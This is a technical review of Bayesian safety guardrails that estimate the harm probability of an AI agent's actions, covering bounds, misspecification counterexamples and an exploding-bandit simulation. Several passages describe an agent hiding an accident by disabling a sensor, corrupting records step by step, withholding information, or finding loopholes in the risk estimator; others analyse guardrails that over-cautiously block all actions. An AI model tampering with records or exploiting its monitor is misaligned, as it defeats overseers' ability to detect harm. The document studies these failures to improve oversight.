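Overestimating the truth's prior weight weakens the guarantee quickly, because the limit on the failure probability is α/P(*i\**). If α is just under 5 × 10⁻⁵, the limit is 5 per cent for a prior weight of 0.001. If the weight is in fact 0.0001, the limit is 50 per cent, and at 0.00005 or less there is hardly any guarantee left. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the truth's prior weight, but admit that they have no general guidance on how to estimate that weight.

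A tiny α can work when the hypotheses are few and the data separate them well. In a toy example, Cohen and colleagues gave their imitator about half a million models of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, and set α to 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weights, the failure probability is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the travel agent to choose at an average of 487 of 32,768 steps, and no client left.

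Data from before deployment can also help, and Cohen and colleagues suggest treating the posterior at the end of a training period as the new prior. If half of the remaining weight is on models that confidently make a wrong prediction, one observation nearly doubles the weight of the truth. About 90 such observations would raise it from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, or roughly 0.001. The designer would still have to estimate the new weight. The increase can also be much slower. In the worst case that Cohen and colleagues describe, many models almost agree with the truth and each disagrees at a different step, so the data remove them one at a time.

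Some other guarantees depend far less on the prior weight. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a limit on how far its agent can fall short of the agent's best mentor, a trusted human or policy that sometimes acts in the agent's place. That limit depends on the truth's prior weight only through ln(1/P(*i\**)), which is about 69 for a 100-bit hypothesis, where 1/P(*i\**) is about 10³⁰. But the limit applies to total performance over time, and a guardrail has to judge each action separately. For a single action, the example with the zeros and ones shows that the truth's weight can fall by a factor of δ and stay there.

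### Comparing each hypothesis with its own prior weight

The designer can avoid guessing P(*i\**) by having the guardrail keep each hypothesis whose posterior weight is at least δ times its own prior weight, instead of comparing every posterior weight with the same α. By Proposition 4.2, the probability that the true hypothesis always passes this test is at least 1 − δ.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove a general version of this result. They divide the prior weight of the true hypothesis by its posterior weight. This ratio starts at 1 for any prior and is a martingale when the true hypothesis generates the data, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) restates the result, and both papers apply it to sampling without replacement, where each draw changes the odds for the next. In one of Waudby-Smith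 and Ramdas's examples, an urn holds 650 green and 350 red balls. After 61 draws, an observer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that most of the balls were green, and the conclusion would be valid even if the observer had checked after every draw.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of a hypothesis's posterior weight to its prior weight equals the likelihood of the data under that hypothesis divided by the prior-weighted average likelihood across all hypotheses. In the reactor example, the likelihoods are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01 and the average is 0.05, so the ratios are 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2. If δ is 0.05, all three ratios exceed it and all three hypotheses pass. The true hypothesis fails only if the average likelihood is more than 20 times the likelihood under the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most 1 in 20.

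A poor prior doesn't invalidate this method. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that a prior with almost no weight near the truth only made their confidence sets wider. But the set can be too wide for a guardrail to use, because it isn't guaranteed to be finite. Before any data arrive, every ratio is 1, so the set includes every hypothesis.

More data don't solve this if any computer program can be a hypothesis. At least one hypothesis always has a ratio of 1 or more, because the ratios average 1 when weighted by the prior. A longer program can make the same predictions as that hypothesis for everything observed so far, but predict disaster if the agent now takes the proposed action. It has the same likelihood, and therefore the same ratio, so it passes the test too. Its extra length lowers its prior weight, but the test compares its posterior weight only with that lower prior weight. The guardrail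 would reject every action for which such a program exists, which is the problem that α was meant to solve.

The ratio test is most useful for a finite list, or in combination with α. Both tests rely on the truth's posterior weight staying above δP(*i\**), so a guardrail could consult only the hypotheses that pass both without increasing the failure probability. The combined set is finite, but choosing α again requires an estimate of P(*i\**). Adding the ratio test removes some simple hypotheses that started with a large weight and have since predicted poorly. For example, a hypothesis with a prior weight of 0.3 and a posterior weight of 0.001 passes an α of 0.00005 but fails the ratio test at δ = 0.05, which requires a posterior weight of 0.015.

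Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that the intersection of all the sets so far has the same guarantee as the sets themselves, because the guarantee is that the truth is in all of them at once. A guardrail could therefore permanently stop consulting a hypothesis once it leaves the set, even if its weight later recovers.

### Risk over many actions

Proposition 4.5 limits the harm probability of each accepted action to C. The risk over a whole deployment follows in two steps. First, with probability at most δ, the truth is missing from the plausible set at some point. Second, whenever the truth is in the set, an accepted action does harm with probability at most C, given everything that has happened so far. Over T accepted actions, the probability of at least one such harm is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, T × C. Adding the two gives

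$$P(\text{harm within } T \text{ accepted actions}) \;\le\; \delta + T\,C$$

The actions don't have to be independent, but the oracle must have all the information the agent has about their likely results. For example, an agent that noticed a stuck valve but didn't report it could choose an unsafe action that looks safe on the oracle's data.

The failure probability δ applies once to the agent's whole run, however long, because Ville's inequality covers all times together. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which concerns agents that accept human correction, uses the more common method of adding up a failure probability for each round. If the guardrail had a separate 5 per cent chance of dropping the true hypothesis at every step, such a sum would exceed 1 after 20 steps.

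The term T × C grows with the number of actions, T, so C has to be well below 1/T. With C = 0.01 and 100 actions, the term equals 1 and the bound gives no information. If the actions are independent, the risk is about 63 per cent, as in the earlier example, so the sum overstates it. In their later work on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues define the remaining risk over a whole trajectory and compare it with the risk if the system had always abstained.

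A designer could keep the total risk to 6 per cent over 1,000 accepted actions by setting δ to 0.05 and C to 0.00001. For a million actions, C would have to be 10⁻⁸, and the guardrail could accept an action only if the chance of harm was at most one in a hundred million under every hypothesis in the plausible set.

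## Counterexamples: when the true hypothesis is missing or cannot be told apart

Every guarantee so far assumes realizability, which means that the true hypothesis is on the list. Statisticians call a list without it misspecified, and they regard misspecification as normal. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that a poor prior matters less as data accumulate, but that more data generally do not make up for a model that leaves out the truth.

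### Two wrong coins

Bengio and colleagues give a simple example in an appendix. The truth is a fair coin, but the oracle gives the fair coin a prior weight of zero. It splits its weight equally between a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, which is more than one half, and a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − *p*. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each tail divides them by the same number, so

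$$\log\frac{P(\text{heads-heavy} \mid D)}{P(\text{tails-heavy} \mid D)} = (\text{heads} - \text{tails})\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The surplus of heads over tails is a random walk without drift. It reaches arbitrarily large positive and negative values infinitely often, so the weight of each biased coin forever swings between values arbitrarily close to 1 and arbitrarily close to 0.

The oracle's posterior nearly always puts almost all its weight on one of the two hypotheses, although both are false. If *p* is 0.7, a surplus of 10 heads already gives odds of nearly 4,800 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 93 per cent chance that the odds favour one of the coins at least that strongly. If the heads-heavy hypothesis gave some action a harm probability of 0.001 and the tails-heavy one gave it 0.3, the guardrail's verdict would usually depend on whether heads or tails happened to be ahead.

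The paper's main text cites this example to show that Proposition 3.1 needs i.i.d. data. But the tosses are i.i.d., and the proposition's conclusion fails because the prior gives the true hypothesis no weight.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, had described the general pattern. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses, the "asymptotic carrier", which may have several members, but it need not converge within that set. Other model scores can also depend on chance. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) considers a score that estimates the probability that each model is the closest to the truth. When two models are equally close, each model's score is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1, so the paper proposes a softer score.

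### A risk of twice the limit

Exact ties are unusual. Normally one wrong hypothesis fits the data better than the others, so the posterior settles on it, which can be worse for a guardrail.

Suppose an action has a true harm probability of 0.02 and the guardrail has C = 0.01, so the guardrail should reject the action. The oracle has two hypotheses with equal prior weights, one with a harm probability of 0.001 and the other with 0.3. The data are independent records of the same action at other plants, each showing whether harm followed.

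The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is about 0.041 for the 0.001 hypothesis and 0.276 for the 0.3 hypothesis, so the posterior settles on 0.001. Each safe attempt multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.001 hypothesis by 1.43, and each accident divides them by 300. About 16 safe attempts therefore offset one accident, and at the true rate there are 49 safe attempts for every accident. The posterior would settle on the 0.001 hypothesis at any true rate below about 0.059.

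The table shows when each rule starts to accept the action. The number of records is how many it takes for the expected log-odds to reach the level in the middle column.

| Rule | Odds for 0.001 at which it accepts | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior-average rule | 32 to 1 | 15 |
| Cautious hypothesis from the i.i.d. proof | 300 to 1 | 24 |
| Worst-case rule with α = 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 1 | 59 |

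The more cautious rules reject the action for longer, but all three eventually accept an action twice as risky as the limit allows. Reducing α to 10⁻¹² only moves the last number to 118. An operator who trusted the list would calculate a failure probability of at most α/P(*i\**) = 10⁻⁶/0.5, or two in a million, but failure is certain in the long run.

In the records, about 20 of every 1,000 attempts end in harm, but the surviving hypothesis predicts only one. Posterior weights do not reflect this mismatch, because they compare the hypotheses only with each other. A separate test of fit would soon reveal it here, but could not do so for an action that nobody has tried.

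### Why the best fit can be wrong about harm

At least 0.001 is closer to 0.02 than 0.3 is. The posterior can also abandon a hypothesis that has the harm probability exactly right.

Suppose an accident has a true probability of 0.001 per observation, and a valve is open half the time, independently of accidents. One hypothesis is right about the valve but gives accidents a probability of 0.0001. The other is right about accidents but gives the valve a 0.53 probability of being open. The first hypothesis has a divergence of 0.0014 from the truth, and the second has a divergence of 0.0018. The posterior therefore settles on the first, which underestimates accidents tenfold, and after about 35,000 observations the expected log-odds in its favor correspond to odds of a million to one. This happens because the divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts all the data, and accidents are a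 very small part of it.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, note that the best-fitting member of a class, often called the "pseudo-truth", is often of no interest in itself but suits certain tasks. In a standard linear model with fixed noise, for example, it also gives the best predictions under squared error. The best fit has no comparable link to the harm probability of an untried action.

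Bengio and colleagues remark that Proposition 3.1 can be adapted to cases where the true hypothesis is missing. The set of hypotheses with minimum relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) takes its place, and the total posterior weight of this set tends to 1. This gives a version of the i.i.d. harm bound, but only relative to the hypotheses in the set. In the example with a true risk of 0.02, the set contains only the 0.001 hypothesis, so the adapted bound guarantees an estimate of at least 0.001. In the coin example, the set contains both biased coins and has all the weight from the start, but that weight keeps shifting back and forth between them. The one-line proof then covers only whichever coin has more weight at the time, which may be the one that predicts less harm.

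The remark applies to i.i.d. data. The supermartingale argument for dependent data cannot be repaired as easily, because the true probability of the next observation no longer cancels when the true hypothesis is not on the list. In the 0.02 example, an accident multiplies the odds against the best-fitting hypothesis by 300 and a safe attempt multiplies them by 0.70, so their expected value grows by a factor of 0.02 × 300 + 0.98 × 0.70, or about 6.7, with each record. Ville's inequality then gives no lower bound on the weight of even the best-fitting hypothesis.

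With infinitely many hypotheses, even the move towards the best fit needs further conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the best-fitting hypotheses, at a rate that depends on the size of the class and on how much prior weight lies near those hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen showed by simulation that this can fail without such conditions. For each data point they tossed a fair coin. On heads they drew an input at random and an output that was pure noise around zero, and on tails they recorded the point (0, 0). Their models were curves of varying complexity, all of which assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The best-fitting model was a flat line at zero, which had substantial prior weight. Yet as the data grew, the posterior moved to ever more complex curves that predicted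 badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise uniform, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well, so the failure came from the uneven noise that the points at (0, 0) introduced, even though those points lie exactly on the right line.

### Repairs from statistics

The most common fix is to raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule, so that each observation counts for less. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, sets the rate from the data. In a version of their experiment with 100 data points, it set the rate to about 0.4 and predicted well. In the 0.02 example, a rate of 0.4 would keep the 0.3 hypothesis in the plausible set for about 147 records instead of 59, but the posterior would still converge on the 0.001 hypothesis.

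A designer can also replace the likelihood with a loss function, another measure of how badly a hypothesis does. Jewson reviews many loss functions and notes that, when the model is wrong, different ones lead to different hypotheses. Squared error would still favour 0.001 here. A loss that penalised underestimates of harm heavily enough would favour 0.3, but the designer would have to decide how heavy to make the penalty. Jewson also warns that the scale of a loss needs calibrating before the resulting weights can be used as measures of uncertainty.

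Some newer methods replace the prior and likelihood with a model of future data. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) finds that one of these methods also settles on a pseudo-true value and can be severely overconfident. The paper reduces this overconfidence by combining results from many resampled versions of the data, which gives more conservative ranges. However, a conservative range around the wrong value may still leave out the truth.

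A more promising idea for this example is to judge the hypotheses by how well their weighted average predicts. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) takes a prediction-oriented approach to misspecified models. If the oracle chose weights this way, it would give the 0.3 hypothesis a weight of about 0.064, which makes the average match the true rate of 0.02. That hypothesis would then stay in the plausible set for any α up to that weight, and the worst-case rule would keep rejecting the action. But this works only because the data include the outcomes of the action itself.

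### Harm and the record of harm

A different problem arises when the right hypothesis is on the list but the data cannot separate it from a wrong one. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses that differ about what H means. Under the "occurred" hypothesis, H = 1 when harm has occurred, and under the "recorded" hypothesis, H = 1 when the record shows harm. As long as the record is accurate, both predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value however much data the oracle collects.

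If the record fails, the data favour the wrong meaning. Suppose the two hypotheses start with equal weights and an agent hides an accident by disabling a sensor, so the oracle observes "no harm". If this observation had a probability of 0.001 under the "occurred" hypothesis and nearly 1 under the "recorded" one, a single hidden accident would cut the weight of "occurred" from one half to about 0.001. A second would cut it to about one in a million. "Recorded" is now the true hypothesis in the theorems' sense, because it generates the observations. The harm bound still holds for it, but now limits the probability that the record will show harm, which an agent can reduce by breaking the sensor.

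Bengio and colleagues suggest stopping this before the first failure. As α approaches zero, the probability that both hypotheses stay in the plausible set for as long as the record works approaches 1. If tampering with the record counts as harm under the "occurred" hypothesis, that hypothesis assigns a high probability of harm to disabling the sensor, and the worst-case rule rejects the action. As long as the guardrail keeps both hypotheses, it can block the first act of tampering without finding out which meaning is right. Cohen and Hutter had proved a related result for their pessimistic agent, which with high probability never causes an unprecedented event except when a mentor chooses the action.

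The argument depends on several conditions. The "occurred" hypothesis needs enough prior weight for the chosen α. A prior based on program length may give it very little, because a sensor reading is much easier to describe than harm in the human sense. Tampering has to count as harm even if nobody is hurt at that moment. The hypothesis also has to predict the tampering in advance. If an agent corrupts the record through a series of ordinary-looking steps, each step may have a harm probability below C.

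Finally, the data must have been recorded correctly up to that point. A sensor whose battery dies just before an accident affects the weights in the same way as sabotage, so the guardrail could lose its protection before the agent tries anything. The guardrail could also be too cautious. A hypothesis that counts replacing a faulty sensor as tampering may fit the data just as well, and the guardrail would then block the repair.

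### A class that contains everything

The direct way to avoid omitting the true hypothesis is to make the list so long that it leaves nothing out. Cohen and Hutter point to the class of all semicomputable world-models, whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below without showing how close it is. The class is still countable, and they consider it large enough to make the assumption of realizability "innocuous". The examples with the coins and the 0.02 risk then no longer apply, because short programs can produce probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. But Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the posterior is intractable in general. The true hypothesis may also need a very long program, which forces α down to the tiny values in the earlier table.

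A practical oracle has to use a smaller class of hypotheses. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, a 2020 post by Diffractor, written with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, argues that this class will not include the truth. The oracle can only use hypotheses it has enough computing power to evaluate, while the real world contains the oracle itself and may contain even more complex systems. Even Solomonoff induction, the standard idealized method of prediction with a universal class, has this problem. It would need a halting oracle, a device that determines whether any given program will ever stop, and none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains such a device.

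The true hypothesis is harder to include when the environment contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, and if both players use such strategies, both assumptions are false. Finding a natural, general class that avoids this is known as the grain of truth problem, and it remains open. A guardrail could face the same difficulty with an agent that learns how the guardrail responds.

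A large class that contains only a close approximation to the truth can be enough for common actions, but may not be for rare ones. By Pinsker's inequality, two probabilities of the same event differ by at most the square root of half the divergence between them. If the best-fitting hypothesis has a divergence of 0.0001 per observation and every observation records the outcome of the same action, its harm probability for that action is within about 0.007 of the truth. But if the action appears only once in 10,000 observations, the divergence for that action could be as high as 1, and the inequality then allows an error of up to 0.71.

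### Hypotheses that leave things open

An exact hypothesis has to get everything right, including valves and weather that have nothing to do with the harm in question. Bengio and colleagues list partial hypotheses among their open problems. People considering a dangerous decision tell cautious "stories" about what could go wrong, without a theory of everything else, and a bound based on such partial explanations might remove the need for one hypothesis that models the whole world correctly. Bengio and colleagues don't derive such a bound. A basic obstacle is that a story about a blocked coolant line doesn't specify a probability for most of the data. Without that likelihood, Bayes' rule can't give the story a posterior weight.

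Infra-Bayesianism represents each such hypothesis as a set of probability distributions, from which an imaginary adversary, nicknamed Murphy, may choose any member. In the simplest version, the set is closed and convex, which makes it a credal set. Diffractor's example is a sequence in which every other bit is 0. A hypothesis can specify those bits and leave the rest completely open.

Realizability then requires only that the world stay within the limits set by one of the hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call this assumption "much weaker and more realistic". They describe a household robot that can predict its own movements and those of objects quite well, but can only narrow people's behaviour to a range of possibilities. In the earlier example, a hypothesis that only bounded the harm probability between 0.001 and 0.05 would be true.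 Its worst case is 0.05, so a guardrail that used it would reject the action.

This approach still assumes that the list includes a true set, and that set must be narrow enough to be useful. A set that allows any probability of harm between 0 and 1 is always true, but it would block every action. Updating is also harder than with single distributions. Diffractor shows that applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in a set can lead an agent to abandon a plan that was best by its own earlier standards. The full theory avoids this by also tracking the value the agent expected from events that did not happen.

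Most of the concrete results concern bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees the outcome. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gave each arm a fixed but unknown credal set and measured the learner's regret, the reward it loses compared with what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a wider range of decisions, but without an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak then found a special case, with linear rewards and constraints, that a learner can solve in polynomial time. The learner's regret over T rounds grows roughly as the square root of T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They also proved that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, and such problems are believed to have no efficient algorithm.

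Low regret, like the limit for Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, concerns total performance, so it allows a few very bad rounds. The simpler of Kosoy and Pathak's two learners also explores on purpose. If its current estimate leaves no possible outcome for some arm, it plays that arm to learn more. With a reactor, a single such trial could cause the accident.

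## Simulation: the exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues also tested the rules in a simulation small enough for a computer to calculate every posterior weight exactly. The true hypothesis is always among those considered. Errors therefore can't come from a missing hypothesis or a poor approximation, and the results mainly show how much reward an agent gives up to have fewer accidents.

### Ten arms and a hidden list

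The agent plays a bandit with ten arms. At the start of each episode, the program gives every arm ten random features, each 0 or 1, and shows them to the agent. It also draws a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s. An arm's mean reward is the number of places where its features and the hidden list both have a 1. Each pull returns this mean plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Each hypothesis is a guess at the hidden list. There are 1,024 possible lists, each with a prior weight of 1/1,024. Because arms share features, pulling one arm also provides evidence about the others.

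The agent updates the weights after each pull and picks its next arm at random, favouring arms with a higher expected reward. It uses a Boltzmann policy with a temperature of 2, so two extra points of expected reward multiply an arm's odds by about 2.7. The agent's choices depend on earlier rewards, so the observations are not i.i.d.

An episode lasts at most 25 steps. If a reward exceeds a threshold E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. This explosion is the harm event. Bengio and colleagues set E to about 4.1, an estimate of the best arm's mean reward, averaged over random features and hidden lists. This threshold leads to the following risks.

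| Mean reward of the arm | Share of arms | Chance of an explosion per pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 19% | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.017 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.45 |
| 5 or more | 8% | 0.81 or more |

Bengio and colleagues deliberately linked high reward to danger, to imitate cases where what a user wants to maximize, such as profit, conflicts with safety. If the highest-reward arms were also the safest, an agent that pursued reward would avoid most explosions without a guardrail, and the test would show little about guardrails.

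The design also makes harm unusually easy to learn about. A reward of 3.9 does no damage but is evidence that the arm may be dangerous. If two lists differ by one point in an arm's mean reward, each pull of that arm adds 0.5 to the expected log-odds, so about nine pulls move the odds from even to 99 to 1. The rare accidents in the earlier table required thousands or millions of observations.

### Four guardrails

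Before each step, a guardrail checks all ten arms and forbids any whose estimated harm probability exceeds C. If it forbids all ten, the episode ends. The four guardrails in the experiment differ only in how they estimate this probability.

The worst-case rule uses the highest harm probability in the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues ran it with many values of α. The posterior-average rule uses the average harm probability over all 1,024 lists, weighted by their posteriors. A third guardrail uses the cautious hypothesis from the i.i.d. proof, the list with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. The simulation violates two assumptions of that proof, because the data are not i.i.d. and different lists can make identical predictions. For example, if two features always occur together, swapping their values in the hidden list does not change its predictions.

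The last guardrail uses the true harm probability, calculated from the hidden list. No real guardrail could do this, but it shows how many explosions a given C allows even when the harm probability is known exactly.

### Deaths and rewards

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and recorded the average reward and the average number of deaths (explosions). With that many episodes, the standard error of a death rate is at most half a percentage point.

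| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero at small C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | Zero at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with cheating |
| Worst case, α near 0 | Few, even at larger C | Low |
| Worst case, middling α | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average |
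| Worst case, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then falling at C = 0.1 |
| I.i.d. rule | Similar to the worst case with a small α | Similar to the worst case with a small α |

Even the cheating guardrail allows many deaths at C = 0.1, because C limits the risk of one action and an episode can have 25 actions. If every action had a harm probability of 0.1, 93 per cent of full-length episodes would end in an explosion. The real risk is lower because no arm has a harm probability between 0.017 and 0.13. At C = 0.1 the guardrail accepts only arms with a mean reward of 2 or less, so the risk over an episode is at most about 35 per cent. At C = 0.01 it accepts only arms with a mean reward of 1 or less, and the risk is at most about 2 per cent.

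The posterior-average rule can accept arms that the cheating guardrail would reject. Before the first pull, an arm with four 1s among its features has an average harm probability of 0.068, so the rule accepts it at C = 0.1. But in 5 cases out of 16 its mean reward is 3 or 4, and each pull then has at least a 13 per cent chance of causing an explosion. An explosion ends the episode and any further reward, which helps explain why this rule usually earns less than the cheating guardrail.

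### Why a small α blocks almost everything

The first step of an episode explains much of the over-caution. All 1,024 lists have equal weight at that point, so any α up to 1/1,024 keeps all of them in the plausible set. The worst-case list is all 1s, and under it an arm's mean reward is the number of 1s in its features. An arm with five 1s, the most common number, has a worst-case harm probability of 0.81, although its average harm probability across the lists is only 0.14.

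At C = 0.1, an arm passes the worst-case rule only if it has at most two 1s, and about one arm in 18 does. The next table gives the share of episodes in which each guardrail would reject all ten arms at the first step, so the agent would never act.

| Guardrail | C = 0.1 | C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 3% | 20% |
| Posterior average | 1% | 57% |
| Worst case with α up to 1/1,024 | 57% | 90% |
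| I.i.d. rule | 57% | 90% |

The i.i.d. rule rejects the same actions as the worst-case rule here because, with equal weights, the list with the largest product is the one that predicts the most harm. The posterior-average rule also stops most episodes immediately at C = 0.01, so its perfect safety record at small C probably comes partly from doing nothing.

An agent that can't pull any arm never collects the data that could rule out the pessimistic lists. Even if one arm passes, it has at most two 1s at C = 0.1, so the agent learns about at most two features from it. An arm with five other features would look as dangerous after 20 pulls as it did at the start. Proofs about over-caution often include a mentor who can take an action that the agent may not try alone.

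### Why a large α lets explosions through

When α is 1, the guardrail uses only the top-ranked list, so one wrong digit in that list can change the estimate a lot. If an arm's true mean reward is 4 but the list has 3, the estimate is 0.13 instead of 0.45.

Early in an episode, the ranking may also depend on how the program breaks ties. With α = 0.1, the plausible set at the first step has ten of the 1,024 equally weighted lists. If the program numbered the lists in binary from zero, none of those ten would contain more than three 1s. The guardrail would then estimate every arm's harm probability at 0.13 or less, even for an arm that was almost certain to explode.

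The extra risk raises the average reward up to a point, because the agent can pull better arms. At C = 0.1 and high α, early explosions become so frequent that the average reward starts to fall.

Intermediate values of α avoided both extremes, but the worst-case rule did not consistently outperform the posterior-average rule at these values. It sometimes had more deaths and less reward, and sometimes fewer deaths and more reward. These results only weakly support the worst-case rule, which is probably also harder to compute.

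However, the simulation is also unusually favourable to averaging. The program draws the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the oracle uses as its prior, and the oracle calculates the posterior exactly. The average is therefore perfectly calibrated over many episodes, so 5 per cent of all the actions to which it assigns a harm probability of 0.05 would cause an explosion. The argument for the worst-case rule depends on situations where the oracle gives too little weight to the truth.

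A harder test could draw hidden lists made mostly of 1s while the oracle kept its uniform prior. The posterior average would tend to underestimate harm, at least until the data corrected it. For a small enough α, the worst-case bound would still hold with the same failure probability, because every list would have a prior weight of 1/1,024.

### High estimates for the wrong arms

In a second test, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. The agent pulled arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes with no guardrail, and explosions did not end the episodes.

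The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α/P(*i\**), which here is 1 − 1,024α. The observed frequency was far above this bound for larger α, but the bound is negative for any α above 1/1,024, so any frequency would exceed it.

At large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, which is roughly the risk of an arm with a mean reward of 4. The high overall frequency therefore came from less dangerous arms.

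A deliberately bad estimator shows how this can happen. Suppose a guardrail always estimated the harm probability at 0.14. By the first table, that estimate would be high enough for the about 78 per cent of arms with a mean reward of 3 or less, but too low for every arm with a mean of 4 or more, which are the arms a guardrail most needs to catch. At C = 0.2, this guardrail would accept everything.

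Random pulls may also make the problem look smaller than it would be for a guarded agent. A guardrail removes arms with high estimated risk, so the dangerous arms that remain are the ones whose risk it has underestimated. The agent then favours arms with a high expected reward, which in this bandit tend to be the dangerous ones. When the theorem's guarantee holds, it covers all arms at once, so it still applies to whichever arms the agent selects. A guardrail that overestimates risk frequently on average can still underestimate it for those arms.

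### How much of the experiment the theorem covers

With prior weights of 1/1,024, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005 to limit the failure probability to 5 per cent. It gives no guarantee if α is above about 0.001.

| α | Limit on the failure probability | Lists in the plausible set at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1% | 1,024 |
| 0.00005 | 5% | 1,024 |
| 0.0005 | 51% | 1,024 |
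| 0.001 | None | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | None | 100 |
| 0.1 | None | 10 |

Every α with a guarantee therefore starts with all 1,024 lists, and in 57 per cent of episodes at C = 0.1 the agent never gets to act. The middling values of α that behave like the average are far outside the guaranteed range. The results are, as Bengio said, "consistent with the theory", but over most of the range of α the theory makes no prediction that the simulation could contradict.

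Learning during an episode can relax the guardrail only slowly at such a small α. Once one list has nearly all the weight, a rival list leaves the plausible set only when the odds against it reach about 20,000 to 1. If the two lists start at even odds and differ by one point on an arm, reaching those odds takes about 20 pulls of that arm, and an episode has only 25 steps.

C would also have to be strict. If δ is 0.05, keeping the total risk from the earlier formula, δ + T × C, within 10 per cent over 25 accepted actions requires a C of at most 0.002.

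### What the simulation leaves out

A computer can check every hypothesis in this world. With ten arms and 1,024 lists, it needs only 10,240 harm probabilities per step. Each extra feature doubles the number of lists and halves the true list's prior weight, so α would have to halve as well. With 100 features there would be more than 10³⁰ lists, too many for any computer to check. The simulation therefore doesn't test how well the rule works with an approximate posterior or an incomplete search.

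Harm is also easy to define and record. An explosion occurs when a reward exceeds E, and the agent can't tamper with the measurement. All hypotheses agree on this definition, so the problem of separating harm from the record of harm doesn't arise.

The agent isn't trying to defeat the guardrail either. It chooses arms at random from those the guardrail accepts, using the same posterior and data. A deployed agent might have information the oracle lacks, or learn which kinds of action the oracle misjudges. Bengio and colleagues list this last possibility among their open problems, asking how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

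The penalties are artificial too. An explosion forfeits only the rest of the episode's reward, so a policy with frequent explosions can still have a high average reward. If the explosion stood for a mass poisoning, that average would be a poor measure of success. Rejecting every action also forfeits only reward, whereas in a chemical plant, failing to act could cause an accident.

### Related simulations

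The public log *Youkad's workspace* covers many other ways to combine harm estimates. It contains 904 runs, ranked by a custom score. The user name suggests that the log belongs to Younesse Kaddar, who co-authored the bandit experiment. The 20 highest-scoring runs all use a maximum harm estimate, usually together with a quantile or some kind of average. The log also includes a plot of deaths and reward against a quantity labelled "alpha".

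The ranking is weak evidence for any one combination. The top run, which pairs the maximum with the 50 per cent quantile, scored 0.845, and the next, with the 75 per cent quantile, scored 0.837. But two other runs with the same label as the top one scored only 0.795 and 0.789, which puts them behind it by several times the gap between first and second place.

Later work on cautious bandits has tested a different rule. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a learner that has no mentor and can cause irreparable damage with one bad action. In each round, the learner sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or runs an existing policy. It runs the policy only within a trusted region of inputs, which it divides into small bins, and it tracks the policy's average reward in each bin.

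Liaw and Plaut ran this cautious learner for up to 500,000 rounds and compared it with always abstaining, always committing and a version of UCB1, a standard algorithm that explores options whose value is uncertain. When rewards had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were common, UCB1 did badly, and the cautious learner kept its regret down by abstaining outside the trusted region.

This supports abstaining to protect against extreme losses, but the learner doesn't weigh hypotheses or limit each action's probability of harm. It can also abstain in one round and still learn from a new input in the next, whereas an episode of the exploding bandit ends if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

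## Theorems on over-caution and deferring to a mentor

A guardrail that rejects an action also stops the agent from learning what the action does. In the exploding bandit, this helped keep rewards low when α was small. With a richer list of hypotheses, the guardrail can keep rejecting the action forever, however much data the oracle collects about everything else.

### A twin of the true hypothesis

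An altered version of the true hypothesis, its twin, makes the same predictions until the agent takes a particular action, *a*, and then predicts harm. Even if *a* is safe, the ratio of the two hypotheses' weights stays at its prior value until someone tries *a*, just as it does for the "occurred" and "recorded" meanings of harm while the record is accurate.

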